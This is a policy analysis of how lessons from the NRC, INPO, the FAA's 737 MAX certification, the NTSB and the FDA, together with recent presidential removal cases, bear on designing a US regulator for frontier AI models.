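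Career decision-makers are the most doubtful of the surviving tools. Since 1886 the Court has allowed Congress to protect some lower-ranking officers from dismissal, and *Slaughter* did not overrule that precedent. But Roberts's reasoning about an unbroken chain of command could extend to those officers, and the government accepted at the hearing that its own argument did. As Gorsuch noted, the administration has also moved to strip ordinary civil-service protection from tens of thousands of posts that it classes as involving policy. Giving even a securely employed official the final decision would be legally risky, because the Court held in 2021 that a politically appointed superior must be able to review patent judges' decisions.

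Congress could still have career staff publish a technical assessment of a model and leave the final decision to the agency's head. The head could depart from the assessment only by explaining why in writing. A president could get a different decision by replacing the head, but could not easily hide that the staff had disagreed. This depends on staff being willing to write an unwelcome assessment, which is less likely if they can lose their jobs over it.

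Separate funding similarly offers limited protection against a president who wants an agency to do nothing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Fed instead of asking Congress for it each year, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, Trump's choice of acting director declined to request the next instalment. To prevent this at an AI agency, a statute would have to make the payments automatic and require the agency to spend them on specified work.

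Narrow criteria may now be legally safer as well as more predictable. Gorsuch wants the Court to respond to the president's new powers by enforcing limits on how much lawmaking Congress can hand to agencies, and he singled out the FTC's authority to define "unfair or deceptive" practices. A statute that required an AI agency to prevent "unreasonable risk" would be open to the same objection. A statute that listed the dangerous abilities, the evidence needed and the permitted remedies would be easier to defend, though Congress would have to update it more often.

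A drafter who includes removal protection anyway should also specify what happens if a court strikes it down. The majority in *Slaughter* did not decide whether the FTC's other powers survive without the protection, and the law firm Paul, Weiss expects companies to use that open question to challenge the agency's existing rules and settlements. Congress could avoid years of similar litigation over an AI regulator by stating that, without the protection, the regulator keeps all its powers or only some, such as testing and publishing results.

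The surviving tools protect a company that officials dislike much better than they restrain one that officials favour. A developer that receives an unjustified order can ask a court to check it against the statute. If officials quietly ignore a favoured developer's violations, the court has no order to review, and the majority in *Slaughter* repeated that the executive decides how aggressively to enforce the law. Congress can narrow this gap by requiring the agency to publish a decision on every covered model, including those it clears, and by letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules, as the FRONTIER Act would.

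## Nuclear power: licensing by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

In 1954 the US Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both promoting and regulating nuclear power. During the 1960s a growing number of critics thought the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power wanted to separate the two functions, according to AllGov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. That year Congress abolished the AEC, gave promotion to a body that later became part of the Energy Department, and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license and inspect plants.

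Congress intended the split to remove a conflict of interest, since an official who gets credit for new reactors has a reason to overlook their faults. Congress also protected the NRC from the White House, much as it had protected the FTC. Commissioners serve staggered terms, no more than three of the five can belong to one party, and they can be removed only for stated causes. Neither the split nor these protections helped companies predict whether or when they would get a licence.

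### Shoreham and the two-step licence

Under the original licensing route, Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, a utility needs a construction permit to build a plant and then an operating licence to run it. For decades, regulators granted the permit on a preliminary design and left many safety questions until the operating licence review. By then the utility had spent nearly all the money, and the plant had to meet whatever rules the NRC had adopted in the meantime.

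In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company announced plans to build a reactor at Shoreham, about 60 miles east of Manhattan, for roughly $70 million. It received a construction permit in 1973. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC began to require emergency plans for everyone within about ten miles of a plant. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that nobody could evacuate the area around Shoreham safely and refused to take part in a plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

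The Shoreham plant was essentially complete by 1984, but the NRC allowed only low-power tests. In February 1989 the company agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar. The NRC granted the full operating licence two months later, but Shoreham never entered commercial service. It had cost about $5.5 billion, much of which customers paid through their electricity bills.

The NRC never finally refused Shoreham a licence. The damage came from a requirement the NRC added after construction had started, and from the years of delay that followed. At 10% interest, a finished $5 billion plant costs $500 million in interest for each year it stands idle, and like the utility networks that Spiller studied, a reactor has no other use. The officials who blocked Shoreham were local, and the NRC's new rule had made their cooperation important. Insulating the commission from the White House did not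 protect the plant from them. The county may well have been right about the roads, but that question should have been settled before 1973.

### What Part 52 and Part 53 settle in advance

In 1989 the NRC adopted Part 52, which moves most of the arguments ahead of construction. An early site permit settles questions about the location and can cover emergency planning. A design certification settles the safety of a standard reactor that any utility can then order. A combined licence authorises both construction and operation, and lists the inspections and tests the company must carry out and the result each must achieve. If the finished plant meets those criteria, the NRC lets the company load fuel, and opponents can get a hearing only on whether the plant meets them. The NRC can still impose new requirements needed for safety, but it must meet a high threshold to reopen settled questions.

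Part 53, which the NRC completed in 2026, suits reactor designs unlike the water-cooled ones the older rules were written for. It sets safety outcomes, such as limits on the radiation dose at the plant's boundary from an accident, and lets the developer propose how to achieve them. A company can use it for a two-step or a combined licence. The developer of an unusual reactor no longer needs exemptions from rules about equipment its design lacks. But the rules it follows are less specific, and it depends more on whether reviewers accept its analysis.

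The NRC bills applicants by the hour, so a slow review also costs them more. It has capped those bills since 1 October 2026. The table lists the main caps from the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

| Application | What approval allows | Standard cap ($337 an hour) | Cap for advanced reactors ($154 an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | Building | $18.3 million | $10.0 million |
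| Operating licence | Running the finished plant | $21.7 million | $10.7 million |
| Combined licence, no earlier approvals | Both | $30.1 million | $14.6 million |
| Combined licence using an approved site and a certified design | Both | $15.0 million | $7.7 million |

At the standard rate, the two-step route can cost up to $40.1 million, a third more than a combined licence. Certifying a new design can cost another $33.6 million, but it lowers the cap on each later combined licence by $9.1 million. On the caps alone, certification pays for itself by the fourth plant. The NRC charges an annual fee of $5.55 million for each operating reactor. Fees cover about 84% of the agency's $971.5 million budget, but Congress decides how much it may spend.

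Construction remained unpredictable even when the licence was settled early. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the first reactors to start up under combined licences, waited nearly four years for approval. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Part 52 protected their owners from another Shoreham, but the licences fixed so much of the design that the builders repeatedly had to ask the NRC for amendments when they changed details on site.

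### The executive order, the dismissal and the new rules

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) sets a maximum of 18 months for a final decision on building and operating a new reactor, and one year for keeping an existing one running. Only a failure by the applicant should pause these deadlines. Trump also ordered the NRC to reduce its staff, though licensing teams could grow, and to write the new rules with the White House budget office and the agency's team from DOGE, his cost-cutting programme.

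The order made facilitating nuclear power part of the NRC's mission, which sounds like a return to the AEC. Congress had already moved in that direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. The act gives the change of mission a statutory basis, but Congress had not asked the president's staff to help draft the rules.

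An order of February 2025 already required independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House budget office for review before publishing them, and the NRC now includes a section on that review in its rules. On 13 June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whom he had first appointed in 2020 and whose term ran to 2029. Trump gave no cause, and *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made such a dismissal very hard to challenge.

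Hanson's dismissal threatens independence more than the budget office's review does. The office reviews only general rules, but commissioners also vote on individual licences, so a president who can dismiss them can influence decisions about particular companies. After the dismissal, the remaining commissioners could reasonably suspect that slow licence reviews would endanger their jobs, even though the White House had not said so.

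The NRC missed some of the order's deadlines. Proposals were due by February 2026, but the NRC didn't publish its proposed 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing until July. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls it perhaps the most consequential in a generation. A final rule on contested hearings followed on 3 November. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), it sets a schedule of about 18 months for complex cases and about 12 for simpler ones. It also reduces what the parties must disclose to each other. After public comment, the NRC dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers. That restriction would have hurt local opponents most.

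The fee caps took effect before the deadlines they are supposed to enforce, which the NRC has left to a later rule. If a review overruns through no fault of the applicant, the NRC cannot charge the extra cost to that company or to other licensees, so taxpayers will presumably pay. An application is not automatically approved when the decision is late. This design is sensible because the agency bears the consequences of its own delay without letting an unexamined reactor start up.

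Staff still have a good deal of discretion over the bill. They can raise a cap after an "applicant failure", which is a problem that a diligent applicant could have avoided, that the NRC did not cause, and that will lead to substantial delay or significant extra work. The NRC's *Establishment and Management of Fixed Fee Caps* (2026) says that the meaning of "diligent", "substantial" and "significant" depends on the facts of each case. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports advanced reactors, objects that no statute authorises these caps. If it is right, a court or a later commission could remove them.

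### Overdue speed or damaged independence

Trump's order notes that 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, while only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. It says the NRC guards against the most remote risks and ignores the pollution from other sources of energy. The second point is strong, because a regulator that is blamed for reactor accidents but never for pollution from coal is likely to be too cautious. The count of reactors is weaker evidence, because utilities cancelled dozens of projects in the 1970s and 1980s for reasons outside the NRC's control, including high interest rates and slower growth in demand.

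Reviews have become faster. In September 2026 the NRC approved construction of the first American BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, after 14 months. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article defending the reforms, notes that this was four months ahead of schedule and 22 months less than an earlier estimate. But permission to build is only the first of the two steps, so the 14 months are not comparable to the four years Vogtle waited for both.

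The same article summarises a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The NRC's workforce fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. About 740 people left, nearly all by resigning or retiring, and 270 joined. Most of the officials and outside parties whom the GAO consulted were not worried about safety or delays, but the GAO considered it too soon to judge whether new methods had made up for the losses. Commissioner Bradley Crowell was less confident, telling senators in May that the most experienced people had gone and that "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The departures are also the main reason the hourly rate for a review rose from $318 to $337, since the agency's overheads are now spread across fewer reviewers.

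The NRC rule reported by FedScoop lets companies reuse safety evidence from reactors that the Energy or Defense Department has already authorised. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, fear that it could bypass civilian oversight, partly because some military data is secret. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and added text confirming that its safety standards had not changed. Reusing good test data is efficient, but relying too heavily on the Energy Department's judgement would partly undo the 1974 split between promoting and regulating nuclear power, because the department also promotes it.

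The NRC is also narrowing the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts that has reviewed reactor safety since the 1950s. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule of 17 November that limits the panel to reviews required by statute and to "novel or noteworthy" issues. The panel would lose its routine role in licence renewals and its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. Its chairman welcomed the change. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections first.

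The order's treatment of radiation limits could make regulation more predictable but also weaken the NRC's independence. The NRC requires plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a standard that leaves companies unsure how low doses must be. The order calls for the commission to consider fixed limits, which would be clearer. But it also rejects the scientific model behind the current approach as unsound, which prejudges a question that the commission's experts are supposed to answer.

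The most visible safety dispute concerns Palisades, a Michigan plant that closed in 2022 and that its owner, Holtec, is trying to restart, helped by a federal loan. On 30 August 2026 a fuel assembly tipped over as workers lowered it into the reactor. NRC inspectors then found that employees in two departments hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. The NRC still approved Holtec's plan to retrieve the assembly. The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026) quotes an adviser to an opposition group who called this "ironic" and said that nine of 15 reactor operators had recently failed an exam. The NRC replied that it had found no violations or significant safety problems at the plant.

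Palisades is weak evidence that the NRC now approves projects without proper scrutiny. The fuel had to be removed, and NRC inspectors exposed the retaliation. The NRC has also extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee to June 2027, which suggests that speed is not its only concern. A refusal would be stronger evidence of independence. In 2022 the NRC rejected an application from Oklo, a reactor company, because it lacked safety information, and a similar decision about a project the White House favours would answer many critics.

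Both readings are probably partly right. The old NRC was too slow, and shorter schedules and known prices help companies plan. But a president who can rewrite the rules in 18 months and dismiss a commissioner without giving a reason has shown the next president how to do the same, and a company that orders a reactor now will still be building it under another administration.

### The industry's own inspectorate

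The nuclear industry also has its own inspectors, whom no president can dismiss. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a valve had stuck open in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the lesson never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. After the accident, utilities realised that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect each other's plants.

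About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities examines a plant and rates it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but chief executives learn how their peers have done, and none wants to be at the bottom. The ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance. The plant's owners belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage to plants and the cost of replacing lost power. The insurer requires them to be members of INPO.

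The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. An accident at one plant can hurt every reactor owner's finances as well as its reputation. Under federal law, if the damage exceeds the plant's own $500 million of liability cover, reactor owners nationwide must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion across all 95 reactors. Each owner therefore has a direct interest in how the worst plant is run. Most utilities also had their own territories when they founded INPO, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor.

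Rees found that INPO still needed the NRC's backing. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and the top executives soon left.

The NRC and INPO both missed serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had let the plant postpone an inspection partly to spare its owner the expense, which shows that a regulator can favour a company even when no politician intervenes.

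### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works on domestic safety mostly borrow general principles. One is "affirmative safety", which requires a developer to show that certain risks stay below preset thresholds, rather than requiring an official to prove danger. Other works recommend a single oversight body with its own technical experts, and a list of reportable incidents that developers draw up in advance.

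Hatz also lists ways in which AI differs from nuclear power. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI advances much faster, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree more about its dangers. The pace of AI progress matters most for licensing. An 18-month decision is quick for a reactor that may run for 60 years, but a frontier model could be obsolete before it was licensed.

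The lesson of Shoreham applies to frontier AI better than the NRC's procedures do. If officials first say what they require when a model is ready for release, its developer will have spent the money before knowing the rules, as the Long Island Lighting Company did at Shoreham. Following the approach in Part 52, the regulator and developer could agree on the tests and the passing results before training begins. But unlike a pump, whose function engineers know in advance, a model may turn out to have abilities that nobody tested for, so the regulator would also need a narrow emergency power.

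INPO has also attracted interest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a mutual insurer for the few leading AI developers, covering only catastrophic risks. It would inspect its members and price their policies based on what it found, doing some of the work that recent bills assign to private verifiers. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects no such insurer to form unless the government requires the coverage. Insurers elsewhere have also failed in this role by accepting box-ticking as proof of safety or by underpricing risks to win customers, though a single mutual would have no competitors to undercut.

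Copying the nuclear industry's shared financial exposure would be harder. To match its $15 billion pool, each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would have to promise $2.5 billion. They could probably afford it, but they compete fiercely. An inspector borrowed from one developer would see another's most valuable secrets, so the inspectors would have to work for the insurer alone. Peach Bottom suggests they would also need the backing of a public regulator with the power to order shutdowns.

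## Aircraft: certification by the FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States, and some AI executives have called for a regulator like it. The FAA settles most of its requirements for a new aircraft early in the design, much as the NRC can do for reactors under Part 52. It then lets the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. Flying became steadily safer for decades under this arrangement, but the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

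### Agreeing the rules before the tests

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases, of which these steps matter most to a manufacturer:

1. The FAA fixes the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. If existing rules do not cover an unusual feature, the FAA writes a special condition for it.
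2. For each rule, the manufacturer proposes a means of compliance, such as a flight test, an analysis or a simulation. The FAA decides in advance whether that method is sound and what result is acceptable.
3. The manufacturer builds and tests prototypes, while the FAA inspects them and oversees the test flights.
4. The manufacturer certifies in writing that it has complied. If the FAA agrees and finds no unsafe feature, the manufacturer is entitled to the certificate. The factory needs a separate production certificate, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate.
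5. If a danger appears later, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, which obliges operators to inspect or repair every aircraft of that type. It usually asks for public comment first but can act at once in an emergency.

A new airliner generally has to meet the rules in force when its manufacturer applied, provided certification takes no more than five years. A similar freeze on rules would have protected the owners of the Shoreham nuclear plant. Many of the rules are also precise. For example, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it.

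A special condition applies to one design, as an is-informed letter applies to one company. But the FAA publishes the condition with its reasons and normally invites comments, so competitors can see what it would require of them. For disputed technical points, the FAA (2010) requires its staff to write "issue papers" that record how they settled each point and keep the agency's position consistent. These papers make it harder for one office to demand more of one manufacturer than of another.

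The timetable is much harder to predict, because the FAA has no general deadline for certifying an airliner. Boeing first flew the smallest version of the MAX in 2018. In May 2026 that version and the largest one were still in the final stages of certification, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*.

### Findings by the manufacturer's own staff

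Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, selected employees of a manufacturer make certification findings on the FAA's behalf. The company pays them, but they are supposed to apply the FAA's rules as an FAA engineer would. Around the time of the crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people.

The FAA delegates certification work because it could not do it all itself. Daniel Elwell, its acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. A manufacturer's engineers also know a new design better than any official, and most of the thousands of compliance findings are routine. Companies like the system because they do not have to wait for a government engineer to become available. In a guide written with industry in 2017, the year it certified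 the MAX, the FAA looked forward to "progressively less direct involvement" in manufacturers' compliance work.

Delegation also offers some insulation from political pressure, since no minister can influence hundreds of engineers over thousands of small decisions. But their employer can influence them, because it sets their pay and wants the aircraft delivered.

### What the FAA did not know about the MAX

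Boeing designed the MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Boeing had it certified as an amended version of the 737, a design from 1967, so unchanged parts could often stay under older rules. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

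The MAX's larger engines sat in a different position and made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

The rule against single faults did not prevent this, because it covers only failures that engineers classify as catastrophic. Boeing placed an MCAS malfunction in normal flight two categories lower because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator,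 compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidance, and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

The FAA was wrong about MCAS in other ways. Boeing's early safety assessment described software that could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees, repeatedly. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the change. Because of that deception, manuals and training materials for American pilots omitted MCAS.

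Delegated staff could have alerted the FAA. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, one of them agreed in 2013 to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra training. In 2016 another asked within Boeing what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, but did not raise the issue with the FAA. Boeing did not make adequate changes.

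On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to handle the symptoms but did not name MCAS in it. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA left the aircraft in service while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

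The House staff blamed faulty assumptions and secrecy at Boeing, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which they considered captured. They cited cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists at Boeing's request. In a draft internal survey, 49% of responding FAA safety employees did not expect the agency to address safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much.

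The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology added to old designs, its engineers did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA were not independent enough. An agreed list of rules and tests protects the public only if the regulator learns when the product has changed. The same problem would arise if an AI developer agreed on its tests before training and then altered the model or its safeguards.

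### The grounding of March 2019

China grounded the MAX on Monday 11 March, the day after the second crash, while the FAA was still calling it airworthy. The European Union followed on Tuesday. That day Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Trump and told him the aircraft was safe. That evening Elwell announced that the FAA had found no basis for a grounding. Canada did the same as the European Union on Wednesday, citing satellite tracking data. A few hours later Trump told reporters at the White House that the United States would ground the aircraft, and the FAA issued its order.

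Muilenburg's call did not prevent the grounding of the MAX, and nobody has shown that it delayed the order. The FAA said that new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage had linked the two crashes, which fits Canada's explanation. But the inspector general reported in 2023 that some FAA engineers had wanted to act sooner, on preliminary figures, while senior officials waited for better data. Because the president made the announcement, the public could not tell whether the FAA had made the decision itself or been told to ground the plane. The FAA could have removed much of that doubt by publishing the order and the evidence for it before any politician spoke.

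Other countries' regulators provided a check that no American statute could have, because a company with access to one president could not keep its aircraft flying everywhere. Their independence also creates uncertainty for the manufacturer. American airlines could fly the MAX again from November 2020, under a directive that required new software, but China kept it grounded until 2023. Trade tensions were high in those years, so Boeing could not easily tell how much of the delay was due to safety concerns.

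### The 2020 law and the production cap

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates findings on critical new features. The FAA also approves the people who join a large manufacturer's delegated unit, and a manager who interferes with their work faces a fine.

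These limits have helped only partly. In 2024 an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them, particularly over pay. In September 2025 the FAA accused a Boeing employee of pressing a delegated colleague to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The agency sought $3.1 million in fines in this and other cases, according to Fortune (2025). That is a small fraction of the price of one aircraft. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on amended designs.

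Congress also relaxed the law for Boeing. The 2020 act gave manufacturers two years before every new airliner would need a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts, which the 737 lacks. Boeing could not certify the last two versions of the MAX in time, and its chief executive suggested it might cancel one of them. In December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. The exemption was defensible because pilots benefit from having similar cockpits in every 737, but a competitor could reasonably conclude that a large enough company can renegotiate a statutory deadline.

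On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA capped production at 38 aircraft a month. The FAA has since loosened both the cap and an older restriction, under which its own inspectors issued airworthiness certificates for new aircraft. The table combines statements by the FAA (2026) with AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*.

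| Date | Who certified each new aircraft | Monthly limit on the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The FAA takes over for the 737 MAX | None |
| 2022 | The FAA takes over for the 787 as well | None |
| January 2024 | The FAA | 38 |
| Autumn 2025 | Boeing and the FAA in alternating weeks, for some aircraft | 42 |
| May 2026 | No change | 47 |
| July 2026 | Boeing, for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft | 47 |

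The alternating weeks served as an experiment. Over eight months, FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff found similar production quality, so the FAA returned the whole task to Boeing. An AI regulator could test private auditors the same way, by repeating a sample of their work. The comparison was imperfect, because Boeing's staff knew the FAA was watching and might be less careful later. It also tested only final checks at the factory. Throughout this period, Boeing kept making findings about designs on the FAA's behalf, the kind of review that had missed the flaws in MCAS, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to make them for three years.

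The cap hurt Boeing far more than the fines, since an airline pays most of an aircraft's price on delivery. It was also open to abuse, because no statute specified when the FAA had to raise it. The agency followed a few quality measures that Boeing had proposed in 2024, and inspected the production lines before each increase. Boeing has not always built as many aircraft as the FAA allowed. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that in September 2026 Boeing was still struggling to hold a rate of 47 because of slow wing production. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, note that a new production line must still pass an FAA audit before Boeing can deliver aircraft from it.

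The FAA made these decisions with little legal protection from political pressure. It is part of the Transportation Department, and its head has a five-year term but can be removed before it ends. Michael Whitaker, who imposed the cap, left on the day Trump returned to office, with more than three years left in his term. Elon Musk had earlier demanded Whitaker's resignation after the FAA proposed fines against his company SpaceX. Trump has also made Boeing orders a prominent part of trade agreements, according to The Spokesman-Review, which gives the White House a stake in how fast Boeing builds. The gradual easing looks more like a response to data than to pressure, since the original cap lasted nine months into Trump's term, and publishing the data would let outsiders check whether it was.

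### Investigators who cannot regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), not the FAA, leads the investigation when an airliner crashes in the United States. It can compel evidence, and it determines the probable cause of the accident and recommends changes. CBS News' *NTSB member who responded to D.C. midair crash fired by White House* describes the NTSB as having no regulatory authority. The FAA must answer the NTSB's recommendations but can reject them.

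Congress took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department in 1974 because an accident may be partly the regulator's fault, and an agency that approved a design has a reason to blame the pilots. The NTSB does not approve designs, so it does not have that reason. In June 2025 it blamed the Alaska Airlines blowout on Boeing's poor training and oversight of its workers, and listed the FAA's ineffective inspections as a contributing cause. Lawyers also cannot use the board's reports as evidence in suits for damages, which makes it somewhat easier for companies to cooperate. The board can ask for more than is practical because it does not have to pay for its recommendations or balance them against other goals, but the FAA can reject such recommendations.

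The NTSB's five members serve five-year terms, no more than three may come from one party, and the statute gives them the same removal protection as FTC commissioners. On 5 May 2025 Alvin Brown, the Democratic vice chair, was dismissed in a short White House email that gave no grounds, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Experts could not remember a similar case, according to WTOP's *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026). The White House later said the reason was Brown's performance.

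In March 2026 Trump dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican member of the NTSB. The Los Angeles Times' *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (2026) reports allegations that he drank on the job, harassed staff and missed at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied them all. If the allegations were true, the old rule would probably have allowed the dismissal. It would also have let Inman contest them in court.

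Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed Brown's suit on 31 October 2026. She accepted that Trump had broken the statute but held, following *Trump v. Slaughter*, that its restriction on removal was unconstitutional. RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026) lists the executive functions she identified, including investigating accidents, assisting law enforcement and issuing binding regulations. The board's regulations mostly concern its own work, such as when an airline must report an accident.

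Nobody has shown that the dismissals changed a finding. The board criticised the FAA seven weeks after Brown left, and its chair was still publicly pressing the Army for safety fixes near Washington in November 2026, according to *NTSB chief presses for safety fixes before Army resumes flights near DCA* (Carter, 2026). Yet when Inman left, the board thanked the president in a statement for his "continuing support", which members with secure jobs would have less reason to do. The board is also short of members. *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August that a retirement would leave three unless the Senate filled a seat by October. Three is the minimum for a quorum, so one more dismissal would then stop the board from adopting reports.

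Friedrich's ruling also affects the idea of an independent institute that tests AI models without regulating them. *Slaughter* left open the possibility of bodies that investigate on Congress's behalf, but Friedrich treated investigation as executive work even at a board that cannot order a safety change. An AI incident board would therefore need to sit within the legislative branch, as the Government Accountability Office does, or operate without removal protection. If it lacked that protection, Congress could still keep it outside the agency that approves models, require it to publish its findings, and give that agency a deadline to respond. Congress could also bar the use of the board's reports in damages suits, so that developers would have less reason to fear reporting a failure.

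## Medicines: review deadlines and political intervention at the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the president can dismiss the FDA commissioner at any time. The commissioner never had the protection from removal that NTSB members have lost. The FDA's drug approvals still became a model for other countries, largely because career scientists judged each drug against a statutory standard and wrote down their reasons. Since 1992 the FDA has also had target dates for reviewing drugs, while the FAA still has none for airliners.

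### From trial design to approval

The drug-approval statute, govinfo's *§ 355. New drugs*, bars anyone from marketing a new drug without an approved application, which must include full reports of the studies done on the drug. In 1962 Congress also required companies to show by "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The law defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, as quoted in the Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972). A well-controlled trial typically compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. Officials still have to judge what is adequate, but a company knows what kind of evidence it must produce.

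A drug company can meet with the FDA to agree on the size and design of a large trial before spending money on it. Under the clause quoted in PocketLaw's *Section 355 New drugs*, any agreement they reach must go into the written record. The FDA cannot change it after testing begins unless the company consents in writing or the director of the reviewing division decides that a substantial scientific issue essential to safety or effectiveness has since been identified. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule for tests agreed before training, requiring a named official to identify the unexpected ability that justified changing them.

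When the application arrives, career physicians, statisticians, toxicologists and other specialists review the data. The FDA can convene an advisory committee of outside experts for difficult cases, and the committee's votes are public but not binding. The agency then approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" listing what is missing. It publishes its staff's reviews of the new drugs it approves, so a company can see how reviewers treated a competitor, but it kept most complete response letters confidential until 2025.

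### The user-fee bargain

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained more about how slowly the FDA approved drugs than about the drugs it refused. Patients with AIDS and other serious diseases wanted faster access, and companies were losing sales. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay fees, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and accepted target dates for its decisions.

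The FDA's original target was to review a standard drug within 12 months and a "priority" drug, one that promises a significant improvement on existing treatments, within six. The standard target fell to 10 months under a 1997 law. Since 2012, the review period for drugs with a new active ingredient has started only after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the totals are 12 and eight months from submission. The FDA aims to meet the target for 90% of applications.

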